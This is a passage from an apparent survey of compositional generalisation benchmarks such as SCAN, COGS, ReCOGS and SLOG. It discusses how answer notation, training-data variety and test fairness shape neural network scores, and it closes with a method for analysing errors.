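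The explanation is plausible but doesn't account for all the results. Deleting the brackets as well should not have lowered the Transformer's score on "Paula" sentences, but it fell to 71.2%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may be due to chance. The LSTM gained nothing from the shorter variables on those sentences, and the change had no significant effect on the structural cases for either network.

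### Variable names missing from training

Two of COGS's three structural cases nest phrases more deeply than the training data does, and the notation is a more serious obstacle in these cases. COGS numbers its variables by word position. Each extra level of nesting adds at least three words, such as "in the box" or "Emma said that", so a sentence at depth 12 is at least 30 words longer than the same sentence at depth 2. Its formula therefore needs higher numbers, many of which never appear in the training data.

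A network chooses each output symbol from a fixed list and learns from examples when to choose it. If the highest number in training is 47, the symbol "48" keeps the random values it started with, and the network has no basis for producing it. Under exact match, every formula that needs x48 is marked wrong, even if the network has handled the nesting perfectly. Linguists call this an out-of-vocabulary problem. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo call both cases practically impossible for networks that write formulas symbol by symbol, and exclude them from their experiments along with three SLOG cases that have the same problem.

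This limits the overall COGS score. A network that got the other 19 cases entirely right and these two entirely wrong would score 19/21, or about 90%, so a score slightly below that may be close to the highest possible with this notation.

To remove the obstacle, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables, so the networks saw high variable numbers and late positions in training but no deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 such examples, both types of network did far better on the nesting cases and beat the best published results.

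### Phrases attached to subjects

In the remaining structural case, phrases like "on the table" modify only objects in training but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). No earlier network of this kind had scored above zero. The numbers again cause part of the difficulty. Objects come late in a sentence, so in training these phrases always go with high numbers. In "Emma was sold the box in the tent", the box is x4 and the tent is x7. In the test sentence, the cake is x1 and the table is x4, but the training formulas never link such a phrase to x1.

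To loosen the connection, Wu and colleagues moved the object to the front in 5% of the relevant training sentences. "The box in the tent Emma was sold" is awkward English but has the same meaning, and now the box is x1 and the tent is x4. This raised the Transformer's score on the case from 0% to 18.6%. They then inserted one to three "um"s into some training sentences, which shifts the numbers without adding meaning, and the score reached 20.5%. With both changes, the LSTM's score rose from 0% to 8.7%.

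These results show that a score of zero was misleading, though most of the difficulty remains. Moisio and colleagues point out that 20.5% is still far from the near-perfect scores on many lexical cases. Moving the objects changes the numbers, but it also shows the network a noun with an attached phrase at the start of a sentence, where the test puts it. Adding participial phrases ("a leaf painting the spaceship") to the training data produced a larger gain, which the next section examines.

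Even a network that has no trouble with numbers might have reason to fail, an objection similar to Baroni's about the jump split. Wu and colleagues note that many languages treat subjects and objects differently, for example in case marking, so a learner could sensibly conclude that subjects don't take such phrases. Moisio and colleagues answer that people easily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never met, and that we can expect the same of a model meant to generalise as people do. If so, the test measures whether a network draws the same conclusion as people. A network that fails could be able to combine phrases but have drawn a different conclusion from the same data.

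### Notation that makes the task easier

Wu and colleagues combined their changes in a new benchmark, ReCOGS, and also made the task harder by replacing the position numbers with random ones. For example, x3 might become 46 wherever it occurs in a formula. Each original training example appears in five versions with different random numbers.

Exact match is too strict a scoring rule for random numbers. ReCOGS accepts a formula's terms in any order and with any variable names, as long as the names are consistent. `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` counts as equal to `table(1) AND sturdy(1)`, because both describe one thing that is a table and sturdy. `table(46) AND sturdy(7)` does not, because the table and the sturdy thing could be different.

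A second version, ReCOGS_pos, keeps the position numbers and is otherwise the same, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the numbering. Both types of network did significantly better with position numbers. On phrases attached to subjects, the Transformer averaged 4.5% with random numbers. Bruns trained the same Transformer design on ReCOGS_pos and measured 19.7%.

Position numbers cause the failures on deep nesting, but elsewhere they help. They let a network get a variable's name from a word's position in the sentence, so it doesn't have to keep track of which number it gave to which noun. Some of a high COGS score may come from this help.

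Bruns's figures also allow a comparison of COGS with the repaired version that uses position numbers. The COGS scores come from Wu and colleagues, and the lexical averages can be calculated from the other figures.

| Transformer's score | COGS | ReCOGS_pos |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases attached to subjects | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Deeper nesting of clauses | 0.4% | 52.4% |
| Deeper nesting of phrases | 8.4% | 40.2% |
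| Average of the 18 lexical cases | 94% | 97% |
| All 21 cases | 81.3% | 88.6% |

The scoring rule, the amount of training data and other things all changed between the two columns, so the table cannot show which change caused which difference in scores. It does show where notation mattered most. Vegner and colleagues conclude from ReCOGS that COGS results can hardly tell us anything about a model's true ability to generalise. That seems right for the structural cases, where scores rose from near zero to between 20% and 52%, but it is too sweeping for the lexical cases, where the average hardly changed.

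### The order of the terms

The changes to COGS that helped with subjects altered the English sentences as well as the formulas. Moisio and colleagues ran a cleaner test on SLOG, which has 17 structural cases with 1,000 test sentences each, according to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026). They changed only the order of the terms in the answers. A SLOG formula is a list of statements joined by "and", so their order within each part of the formula makes no logical difference.

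The largest effect was on questions about an indirect object, such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" In shorthand, with the terms in the order of the sentence, the answer is

`boy(v1), return(v0), Agent = v1, Theme = v2, Recipient = ?, jacket(v2)`

Here v0 is the act of returning, and the question mark stands for the person the question is about. The order that their grammar software generates puts the jacket earlier:

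`boy(v1), jacket(v2), return(v0), Agent = v1, Theme = v2, Recipient = ?`

In the sentence order, the network must write v2 as the theme before introducing the jacket. In all the training questions, whenever a role came before the thing that filled it, the correct entry was the question mark. Networks trained on the sentence order often wrote a question mark in place of v2, so the question mark appeared twice in the answer. This happened in 63.2% of their answers, compared with 18.1% for the other order. These answers are all wrong, so accuracy in the sentence order could not have exceeded 36.8%.

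The same reordering lowered scores in another case, so neither order is better for every case. When the test attached relative clauses to subjects, Transformers scored slightly above zero in three versions with the sentence order and fell back to zero with the new order.

More lenient scoring doesn't remove the effect of output order on learning. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) notes that SLOG, like ReCOGS, already accepts reordered terms and renamed variables. The order still matters because a network writes from left to right, so the order determines what it has already written when it reaches a difficult choice. The paper proposes going further by using a theorem prover to compare formulas, which would make scoring fairer by also treating "not every cat slept" and "some cat did not sleep" as equivalent.

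Benchmark designers and users often make such choices. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) describes an example from ATIS, a set of questions about flights. The terms in the ATIS logical forms were in a somewhat unsystematic order, so before training, the researchers rearranged them to match the order in the questions. Anyone comparing the paper's ATIS scores with others would need to know about this change.

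### Separating a removed shortcut from a harder task

A variant may be harder or easier to learn for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. NACS, for instance, could have been too difficult for any network of that size, in which case the low scores of the cut networks would show nothing about SCAN. The way to find out is to run a second network that differs only in the suspected weakness, and to compare how much each one loses:

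extra loss = (cut on SCAN − cut on NACS) − (full on SCAN − full on NACS).

On the random split, the simple network loses 38.9 points with the link cut and 0.2 with it intact, a difference of 38.7 points, so almost none of the fall comes from added difficulty. On the turn-left split, the same network loses 73.4 points with the link cut and 37.0 with it intact, so about half of the fall would have happened anyway. The GRU on that split loses 73.9 points with the link cut and 3.2 with it intact. These differences are rough, because they rest on three runs each and a score already near zero cannot fall much further.

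When a variant raises scores, the worry is that it has removed part of what the benchmark was supposed to test. This happened with a rewriting of COGS from 2022 that has no variables at all. Models did much better on it, but Wu and colleagues showed that it loses some of the meaning. It renders "A zebra needs to walk" as

`need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`

which says that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, and they need not be the same zebra. Keeping track of who is who is one of the hard parts of interpreting language, and this format lets a model skip it. A good check is whether one can translate every new formula back into the old notation without guessing. ReCOGS passes, because renaming variables consistently loses nothing, while the format without variables fails.

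Variants that enlarge the training set need another control, since more data might help by itself. Moisio and colleagues enlarged the COGS training set by 60% by adding more sentences of the kinds it already contained. The Transformer's score on phrases attached to subjects went from 2.1% to 1.7%, so more data alone did not help there.

A reviewer of ReCOGS worried that people might keep rewriting the formulas until the scores went up. Wu and colleagues accept the risk but think such experiments can be useful as long as every version has the same meaning, because lasting gains would show which notations suit networks. That is a reason to search for a good notation, but it doesn't make the winning format's score reliable. The best of ten formats, like the best of ten seeds, will look better than it is because its score is partly luck, so researchers should choose the format on separate data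 before they run the final test.

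## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can also change only the training examples and keep the test set and answer format the same. On SCAN's jump split, this is enough to raise an ordinary Transformer's accuracy from near zero to near 100%.

### More verbs for SCAN

In the original training set, only three verbs ("walk", "run" and "look") appear in the kinds of longer command that the test uses with "jump". In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added more verbs that follow the same rules, such as "swim" and "clap". "Jump" still appeared only by itself, and just once, without the repetitions that Lake and Baroni had used. They discarded some of the old commands so that the training set never exceeded its original size of about 13,200 examples. As the number of verbs grew, the scores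 of both LSTMs and Transformers on the unchanged test commands rose from near zero to near perfect.

The result held in several variations of the experiment. A Transformer did well with 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number. With 100 other verbs in the training set, networks also learned "jump" from a single longer command, such as "jump twice", instead of from the bare word. When Patel and colleagues isolated ten verbs at once, the best Transformer got 94.5% of 77,060 test commands right.

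The new verbs helped only if they appeared in enough longer commands. In one training set, 10% of the verbs had 500 such commands each, 30% had ten, and the remaining 60% had one. Networks performed poorly with this set, although they handled milder imbalances.

Patel and colleagues also tested an explanation Lake and Baroni had given for the high scores on "turn left", that its output symbol is familiar from other commands. They made WALK the correct action for "jump" in both training and test. A Transformer then scored close to 100%, even though the word "jump" was as isolated as before and there were no extra verbs. Much of the difficulty of the ordinary jump split must therefore lie in producing the symbol JUMP in places where it never appeared in training.

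In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) let the training set grow as they added new primitives. They trained every Transformer for the same number of steps and averaged the results over five runs.

| Size of training set | Jump | Around right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5% | 19.9% |
| 2 times | 77.4% | 73.0% |
| 20 times | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| 200 times | 99.9% | 99.0% |

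One experiment separated the effect of variety from that of size by removing added examples from the 20-fold set for the around-right split until it was no larger than the twofold set. Training on this reduced set gave a score of 96.1%, compared with 73.0% for the twofold set, which has fewer different words. Most of the gain therefore came from variety.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that variety works by making memorisation harder. A network can fit its training data by storing which answer goes with each command, or by learning the rules. Each new word adds more pairs to store but doesn't change the rules. If this is right, frequent repetition should do harm, and it did on GeoQuery, a set of human-written questions about geography. Networks trained on the data in the usual way scored 42.4% on one of its compositional splits. Others trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but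 used only a fifth of the examples for the first fifth of training, with the rest added gradually. They scored 24.8%. When the first portion was limited to a fifth of the primitives instead, the score fell below 2%.

One of their experiments raised the around-right score from 19.9% to 95.5% without adding any information about SCAN's rules. They copied the training set until it was 200 times as large and gave every word and action a new name in each copy, so that "walk left" became "walk2 left2" and so on. Like the original, each copy leaves out its own version of "around right".

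Some of the change is visible in the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. Patel and colleagues found that as they added more verbs, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs on three measures of distance. Zhou and colleagues reduced the embeddings to their main directions of variation. On the most important one, "jump" was at −0.84 after training on the original data, while the other three verbs were between 0.02 and 0.75. After training on the 20-fold set, all four were between 0.41 and 0.75. A network that represents "jump" much as it represents "walk" will tend to treat the two alike. These are correlations, however, and Patel and colleagues do not establish what in training moves the embedding.

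### An easy case and a hard case in COGS

The training data may also explain why some COGS cases are much harder than others. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, examined the ReCOGS versions of two cases: isolated names like "Paula", and phrases like "on the plate" attached to subjects. A Transformer trained from scratch scored 92% when the names were used as subjects and about 0% when the phrases were attached to subjects.

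They argue that the case of the names requires only one inference. Plenty of other names appear as both subjects and objects, so a network that recognises "Paula" as a name already has examples of everything names do. What allows it to recognise the name is the logical form, `LAMBDA a . Paula ( a )`, which has the same shape as the entries for other names. Jabbar and colleagues replaced it with an entry shaped like that of a verb such as "smile":

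`LAMBDA a . LAMBDA e . Paula ( e ) AND theme ( e , a )`

The score on "Paula" as a subject fell from 92% to 3%, and as an object from 81% to 19%, so the network clearly depended on the form of the entry. But the new entry is misleading as well as unfamiliar. It presents Paula as a kind of event, so a person who trusted it would also make mistakes.

In another experiment, Jabbar and colleagues removed every sentence with a name as its subject from the training data, which put names in the same situation as phrases like "on the plate". The score on "Paula" as a subject fell to 22%. Some of that fall must have another cause, because the score on "Paula" as an object also dropped, from 81% to 40%, even though other names still appeared as objects. The training set was smaller, and doubling the number of passes through it may not have made up for this.

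They then added some subjects with "beside" phrases to the training data, while phrases with "in" and "on" still occurred only in objects. The score on the hard case rose from 4% to 87%. A pretrained model, T5, reached 76% without these additions, presumably because its pretraining data contained many English sentences in which such phrases modify subjects. But T5 has 220 million parameters, about 50 times as many as the networks trained from scratch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

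Jabbar and colleagues conclude from these results that the task is well posed for names but not for phrases. The training data contain names in every position that the test uses, but they never contain a prepositional phrase inside a subject. As Wu and colleagues had noted, a learner could reasonably take that gap for a rule. Jabbar and colleagues compare it to a real restriction on English adjectives. English allows both "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat", but only "the cat is asleep", not "the asleep cat". A learner who assumed that every adjective can go in both places would be wrong about "asleep".

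### What makes a test fair

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of a fair test in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They imagine a very simple learner that is told how each training example breaks down into parts, along with the correct value at every step. It memorises what each operation returns for each input and computes new examples from these stored results. A training set is fair if this learner would get every new example right, which will happen if each operation appears in training at least once with every input it can receive.

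Their illustration uses eight logical sentences. Each consists of a truth value (T or F), an arrow meaning "if … then", an operator and another truth value. The operator is either ¬, which reverses a value, or ε, which leaves it unchanged. Four sentences are enough for training:

| Training sentence | What the arrow receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | T, F | F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T, T | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F, F | T |
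| F ⇒ εT | F, T | T |

The arrow has now received all four possible pairs of values, and each operator has received both values. To evaluate the new sentence T ⇒ ¬T, the learner finds in the third row that ¬T is F and in the first row that T ⇒ F is F.

A test that is fair in this sense can still be hard. Geiger and colleagues built fair tests in which a network had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Standard networks failed to generalise, and only networks designed for the task did well. A low score on a fair test is much better evidence against a network than a low score on a test whose training data leave the answer open.

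Taken literally, though, the definition rules out far more than phrases in subjects. A lookup table can return only answers it has stored, and no training answer in the jump split contains JUMP JUMP. The simple learner would therefore fail on "jump twice", and on "Paula" for the same reason. The logical sentences avoid this problem because many phrases share a value, whereas the meanings in SCAN and COGS keep every word distinct. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio and colleagues use a looser reading, under which an operation may fairly receive a new input if the input's logical form has the same shape as those of earlier inputs. Names meet this condition, but none of the three structural cases in COGS does.

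Moisio and colleagues think even the looser requirement is too strict. They point out that Geiger and colleagues present their condition as sufficient for fairness, but then describe it as a minimal requirement. If it is only sufficient, a test can violate it and still be fair.

In *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, Kim and Smolensky (2024) defend the hard case on different grounds. They accept that the training data leave two possibilities open, and argue that such a test is meant to reveal which one a learner prefers. Like Moisio and colleagues, they take people as the standard for models. Nobody had checked whether people would extend a modifier to subjects after seeing it only in objects, so Kim and Smolensky tested this in two experiments with American adults.

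Participants learned a language of eight invented words from 20 short videos of moving shapes. The verb came first in each sentence, and the one adjective followed its noun. In the first experiment the adjective meant "blue", and during training it described only the shape that another shape hit. Participants then had to describe scenes in which the shape doing the hitting was blue. Of 68 people, 26 learned the language well enough to reproduce the training examples, and these 26 attached the adjective to the subject in 88% of the relevant answers.

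They might have been following English, which allows "the blue star hit the circle". In the second experiment, the adjective therefore meant that a shape had cracked as a result of the collision. In a sentence like "The man wiped the table clean", English lets the adjective describe a result for the object but not for the subject. This time 55 of 112 people learned the language, and they gave the expected answer 68% of the time. Seven of the 55 never attached the adjective to a subject.

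Jabbar and colleagues object that these adults had used language all their lives, while the networks started from random numbers. They also doubt that the second experiment ruled out the influence of English, since participants could have meant "the broken circle hit the triangle". The analysis left out more than half of the participants in the two experiments because they never learned the language. Kim and Smolensky tested adjectives because prepositional phrases were too hard to teach. Only 10% of people succeeded with them in pilot studies.

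The experiments show that most of the successful learners made the disputed generalisation from very little evidence. This is a good reason to want it from a model of human language, but it doesn't show that a network without earlier experience should make it. The seven people who didn't generalise this way drew a conclusion that was fully consistent with their training examples.

### More kinds of noun phrase

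Moisio and colleagues asked what a network would need to see in training to generalise to phrases in subjects, if it never saw phrases in that position. They began with a puzzling ReCOGS result. Wu and colleagues had raised the score on the hard case from 0% to 24.7% by adding participial phrases, like "painting the spaceship" in "a man painting the spaceship froze". Wu and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the high variable numbers and late positions of modifying phrases in training.

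Low numbers and early positions do not fully explain the gain, because it also depended on participial phrases in objects, which have nothing to do with either. Wu and colleagues had added participial phrases to both subjects and objects. When Moisio and colleagues repeated this, the score was 32.0%, but it was 0.2% when they removed the phrases from objects and left them in subjects. If the explanation were complete, the phrases in subjects would have been enough, since that is where the test puts the unfamiliar phrases.

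The exact figures are uncertain. The 32.0% is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points, and in a second series with a different output format the two scores were 16.8% and 6.2%. So numbers and word order probably have some effect, but a smaller one than Wu and colleagues supposed.

Moisio and colleagues explain the difference by what each training set shows about noun phrases. If participial phrases occur only in subjects and prepositional phrases only in objects, the data give a network little basis for grouping them in one category. If participial phrases occur wherever a plain noun phrase can, this suggests that all noun phrases are interchangeable however they are built, including "the cake on the table". Moisio and colleagues use "type diversity" for the number of different ways a kind of phrase can be built in the training data. In COGS this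 number is about 400 for nouns but only three for noun phrases, which could explain why networks generalise well to new words but poorly to new structures.

To test the idea, they added one kind of variety after another to the COGS training set. None of the training sets contained a prepositional phrase in a subject. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it, and each score is an average over 12 seeds.

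| Added to the training data | Phrases in subjects |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, only more sentences of the old kinds | 1.7% |
| Participial phrases in subjects | 6.2% |
| Participial phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| Seven more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The top row is the enlarged control set described earlier, which is the same size as the set in the bottom row. Adding tenses serves as another check because it varies the verbs but not the noun phrases. The score went up by only four points, less than half the standard deviation between seeds. Natural English structures alone took the score to about 73%, before the last step added constructions with made-up words, such as "the dog a2 a deck".

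The same approach was less successful on SLOG. Greater variety, together with some changes to the format, raised the average score from 27.7% to 47.7%, but the score for relative clauses in subjects rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

These findings conflict less with those of Jabbar and colleagues than the argument over fairness suggests. On either account, the zero on the hard case comes from information about noun phrases missing from the COGS training data, and better data can correct it. The remaining disagreement is about whether a learner should have managed with the original data. But lack of evidence can't explain every low score. The renamed copies of SCAN added no evidence about "around right", and if anything repeated the same gap 200 times, yet they raised the score to nearly 100%.

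### New words and new structures compared

COGS differs from one case to the next in too many ways for a clean comparison between words and structures. Moisio and colleagues therefore built 120 training sets from an extended version of SCAN and trained 14 Transformers on each, with different seeds, which makes 1,680 networks. The training sets varied independently in three respects:

- the number of extra verbs, from 0 to 90, with "jump" as the test word;
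- the number of extra ways to combine a verb with a direction, from 0 to 90, with "opposite" as the test case;
- the number of extra ways to reorder and repeat three commands, from 0 to 16, with one pattern as the test case.

In each case the training data contained the test item once in its simplest form, such as "walk opposite right", and the test used it inside longer commands. The training sets were nearly equal in size, except for the one with no additions.

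Scores were between 0% and 3% when the training data had little variety of the relevant kind, and reached between 60% and 90% when it had a lot. The pattern was much the same for words and structures. Moisio and colleagues conclude that structures are not inherently harder for Transformers, contrary to several earlier papers. But their structures are unusual in that a single word, such as "opposite", marks each one, so learning a structure is not so different from learning a new verb. Prepositional phrases in COGS come with three different prepositions and have no such marker, so the COGS experiment is better evidence about structures of that kind.

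The 120 sets also show that more variety can lower scores when the amount of data is fixed. With ten extra verbs, adding 90 ways of combining verbs with directions raised the average score on "jump" from 3% to 14%. But with 90 extra verbs, the same addition lowered it from 93% to 76%, presumably because each verb appeared in fewer examples.

### Compound divergence

These results seem to contradict the explanation of difficulty behind CFQ. Keysers and colleagues concluded that compound divergence, a measure of how much the combinations in training and test differ, seems to capture the core difficulty. They divided the same data in many different ways and found that accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for between 81% and 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length between training and test accounted for only 11% to 22%. On the SCAN splits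 with the highest divergence, an LSTM scored 6.1% and two kinds of Transformer scored about 1%, although all three scored at least 99.9% on random splits.

In the SCAN variants of Moisio and colleagues, the correlation between compound divergence and performance is just as strong but has the opposite sign. The average correlation for each of the three kinds of test item is between 0.89 and 0.96, so networks did better where compound divergence was higher.

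Both correlations can hold because the divergence rose for different reasons. Keysers and colleagues moved examples of one fixed dataset between training and test. In that setup, a higher divergence means that more of the test combinations are missing or rare in training, which makes the test harder. Moisio and colleagues kept the test set the same and added new material to the training set. The test combinations still appeared in training at least as often as before, but they made up a smaller share of the training data, which the formula also counts as divergence.

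A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that new words and combinations come to fill nine tenths of the training data, so that the share pₖ of every item that also occurs in the test falls to a tenth of what it was. Each term of the coefficient C(α) contains pₖ^α, so

C(0.1) shrinks by a factor of 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79,

C(0.5) shrinks by a factor of 10^(−0.5) ≈ 0.32.

A compound divergence of 0.50 would rise to 1 − 0.50 × 0.79 ≈ 0.60. An atom divergence of 0.02 would rise much further, to 1 − 0.98 × 0.32 ≈ 0.69.

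Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence at or below 0.02 in their divergence-based splits. In the SCAN variants it jumped as accuracy rose, so those experiments fall outside the conditions under which the negative correlation was found. Moisio and colleagues judge compound divergence too vague to be a general measure of how compositional a split is. That is a fair criticism of using it to compare different training sets, but the original finding still holds for different divisions of the same data.

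### Reading a score together with its training set

These results make it risky to attribute a low score to the architecture alone. The early scores on the jump split were accurate, but many researchers concluded from them that standard networks could not generalise in this way. The same kinds of network later passed the same test with no more training data. Even the order of the training examples can change the result, as it did on GeoQuery.

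High scores also depend on the training data. Networks do well on new words in COGS partly because its training set contains so many other words of the same kind. When Patel and colleagues reduced the number of these other words while keeping the training set at 2,500 examples, scores on the isolated words fell steadily. Success on one kind of test also does not guarantee success on another. Zhou and colleagues trained Transformers on an extended version of SCAN that removes the limit on the number of linked commands. Longer training examples helped the networks with commands up to twice as long as any in training, but made them worse at using "jump". Reducing the maximum length of the training examples from 500 to 62 words raised the score on "jump" from 16.7% to 47.3%.

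Further training can also remove the ability that produced a high score. Patel and colleagues first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then continued training it on the original SCAN set, where "jump" appears only by itself. When they let all of the network's weights change in the second stage, it did very badly on the jump test. When they froze everything except the word embeddings and the output layer, it scored close to 100%. The network had learned enough from the 50 verbs to handle "jump", but further training on the narrower data could undo that learning. A network with a near-perfect score therefore needs to be tested again after any further training.

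## Error analysis

The experiments so far all require training new networks. The wrong answers a network has already given provide evidence without further training, because two networks with the same score can fail in very different ways. A network that lacks a single rule fails on the items that need that rule and gets the rest right, while a network that has no rules fails on scattered items with nothing in common.

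### A network that scores 69.2% on the jump split

In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, Dessì and Baroni (2019) trained a convolutional network, which processes a sentence through a sliding window a few words wide, on SCAN. Averaged over five seeds, the network scored 100% on the random split, 69.2% on jump and 56.7% on around-right. The best LSTMs had scored 1.2% on jump and 2.5% on around-right. The convolutional network's scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of about 2,500 settings for each split, but the best all-round setting still averaged 60.7% on jump and 53.3% on around-right.

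With a score of 69.2%, the network appears to have learned most of the rules. For example, it may have learned "x twice" but not "x thrice", so it could handle "jump twice" but not "jump thrice". This is easy to check in SCAN because each rule belongs to a single word.

One can calculate how such a network would behave. Suppose that model A has every rule except the one for "thrice". It has memorised the answers to commands like "walk thrice" from training, so it fails only when "thrice" applies to a phrase with "jump". Of SCAN's 102 commands without "and" or "after", seven are of this kind ("jump thrice", "jump left thrice" and so on). The other 95 combine into 95 + 2 × 95² = 18,145 commands, which leaves

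20,910 − 18,145 = 2,765

that model A gets wrong. That is 36% of the 7,706 test commands, so model A scores 64%, not far from the convolutional network. Now suppose that model B also scores 64%, but fails on 36% of the commands in every group.

| Test commands | Number | Model A fails on | Model B fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,706 | 36% | 36% |
| With "and" | 3,843 | 36% | 36% |
| With "left" | 5,247 | 36% | 36% |
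| With "around" | 3,822 | 36% | 36% |
| With "twice" | 4,277 | 22% | 36% |
| With "thrice" | 4,277 | 65% | 36% |
| "Thrice" applies to a phrase with "jump" | 2,765 | 100% | 36% |
| "Thrice" applies only to a phrase without "jump" | 1,512 | 0% | 36% |

Grouping the errors by word is enough to tell the two models apart, since model A's error rate for "thrice" is nearly double its overall rate. Finding the exact fault also requires looking at what "thrice" applies to.

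The convolutional network resembled model B. Its error rate was about the same for every command word, and Dessì and Baroni found no sign of a missing rule when they read through its mistakes.

Similar error rates across words do not rule out a missing rule. A model that failed whenever the phrase with "jump" came second would also have similar error rates for most words, although its failures would be perfectly regular. Minimal pairs, which are test items that differ in one element and call for the same rules, can give stronger evidence against a missing rule. The network carried out "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". In the around-right split, it carried out "run around right" correctly but stopped too early on "walk around right".

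No partly learned set of SCAN's rules could produce these results. The rules for "left" and "after" apply to every verb in the same way, and "walk" and "run" occur in the same constructions. The training set for the jump split also contains every command that uses "run" without "jump". A network that had learned only some of the rules should therefore have got both "jump left after walk" and "jump left after run" right, or both wrong.

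A trained network that always picks its most probable output gives the same answer to the same command every time, so its errors differ from the occasional slips people make in mental arithmetic despite knowing the rules. Something about "run" in that command changes the result, which the rules don't allow.

Dessì and Baroni conclude that the network has not learned rule-like generalisations, but they don't dismiss its score. They suggest that the distinction between statistical pattern matching and symbolic composition may be less sharp than researchers tend to assume. This matters for near-perfect scores too, because a network that gets from 1% to 69% without rules might get further in the same way.

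### The steps of an error analysis

The same approach works for other benchmarks, with a few additions.

1. Group the errors. For each test item, record its words, the rules it requires, the position of the new word or phrase, the depth of nesting and the length of the correct output.

2. Compare each group's error rate with the overall rate, allowing for the size of the group. With an overall rate of 36%, a group of 100 items will usually have a rate between about 26% and 46% by chance alone. A rate of 65% among 4,277 items is far outside the range of chance.

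3. Build minimal pairs by swapping elements that the rules treat alike, such as "walk" and "run", throughout the test set. Then count the pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. For model A this would never happen. If errors fell independently on 36% of the commands, it would happen in 2 × 0.36 × 0.64 ≈ 46% of the pairs. Dessì and Baroni say that they often found such pairs but give no count, which would have made their case stronger.

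4. Sort the wrong outputs by type. In an omission, part of the answer is missing. In a substitution, a wrong symbol takes the place of the right one, such as a left turn for a right turn. Wrong binding means that the answer contains the right things but connects them wrongly, for example by making the table the thing that burned instead of the cake. In early stopping, the output is correct as far as it goes but ends too soon.

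5. Repeat the analysis with other seeds. If the same items fail in every run, the cause probably lies in the task or the training data. If each run fails on different items, it probably lies in the random choices made during training.

Networks with similar scores can make different types of error. Dessì and Baroni varied the width of the window through which their network looked back at its own output. With a narrow window, it tended to skip parts of the answer, for example by turning right and jumping three times instead of four for "jump around right". With a wide window, it more often kept the correct length but swapped actions. The narrow window gave better results on around-right, but Dessì and Baroni could not explain why.

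### Errors that follow the grammar

*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) provides a clear example of the pattern for a missing rule. Wei's system uses a neural network to give each word one of 24 grammatical types, and a fixed procedure then builds the logical form from these types. The system averaged 67.3% on SLOG over ten seeds, and its score on 15 of the 17 cases was identical in every run.

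The system scored 41.4% on one of those cases, questions that contain a phrase like "beside a car". Wei divided the 1,000 sentences into ten kinds and found that the system got six kinds entirely right and four entirely wrong. It correctly answered all 414 questions about a subject, such as "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?". It failed on all 586 questions about the object of an active verb, which are built like "What did a mouse award to a girl?". Another case, with a score of 4.7%, split the same way, into 47 right answers and 953 wrong ones. Wei traces all 5,539 of the system's failures to two gaps, one in handling questions about objects and the other in handling phrases attached to subjects.

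The system's design partly explains why the division is so clean. The network learns to predict grammatical types, so its errors should follow the boundaries between types. It also reduces every word to one of 32 codes, which removes much of the variation between words that could scatter the errors.

Wei's explanation for the failures on questions about objects is less convincing than the pattern. In these questions, the verb has no object after it and needs a different type. Wei says this never happens in training because the training data contain no questions. But *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* describes the SLOG training set as including questions like "Who ate the cake?" and "What did Emma eat?". Wei's own comparison also includes a Transformer trained from scratch that scored 97.1% on simple questions about subjects, which it could hardly have done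 without seeing questions in training. Explaining why a model fails therefore requires checking the training data as well as the errors.

The SLOG experiments by Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo show how sorting errors by type can help identify their cause. For questions about an indirect object, accuracy alone would have shown that the order of the terms mattered. But the networks also often wrote the question mark twice, which showed which decision went wrong.

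Moisio and colleagues found another regular error in questions such as "What did Liam notice that Benjamin ate?". The question describes two events, the noticing and the eating, and their version of the logical form states a tense for each. The networks often attached the tense to the wrong event. This was the only fault in 22.9% of the wrong answers from networks trained on data with only one tense, and in 2.6% when the data had seven more tenses. Moisio and colleagues suggest that when every verb is in the same tense, training does little to teach a network which tense belongs to which verb.

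Transformers always score close to 100% on active questions about subjects. The most relevant finding for high scores is that the few errors on these questions are concentrated in short ones such as "Who froze?", "What rolled?" and "What decomposed?". In "A cat froze the cake", the cat is the agent, but in "A cat froze" it is the theme, because freezing happens to it. Most training sentences with these verbs have an object, so the subject is usually the agent, and the networks wrongly treat the subject of the short questions as an agent too.

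An average of, say, 98% would therefore hide a small class of verbs that the networks reliably get wrong. It is debatable whether these errors count against composition, because the networks handle the structure of the question correctly and only get wrong how particular verbs behave without an object. Both kinds of error matter to someone who wants to know whether a model can interpret new sentences, but only errors in structure would show that it cannot combine familiar parts.

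### Errors predicted from a program

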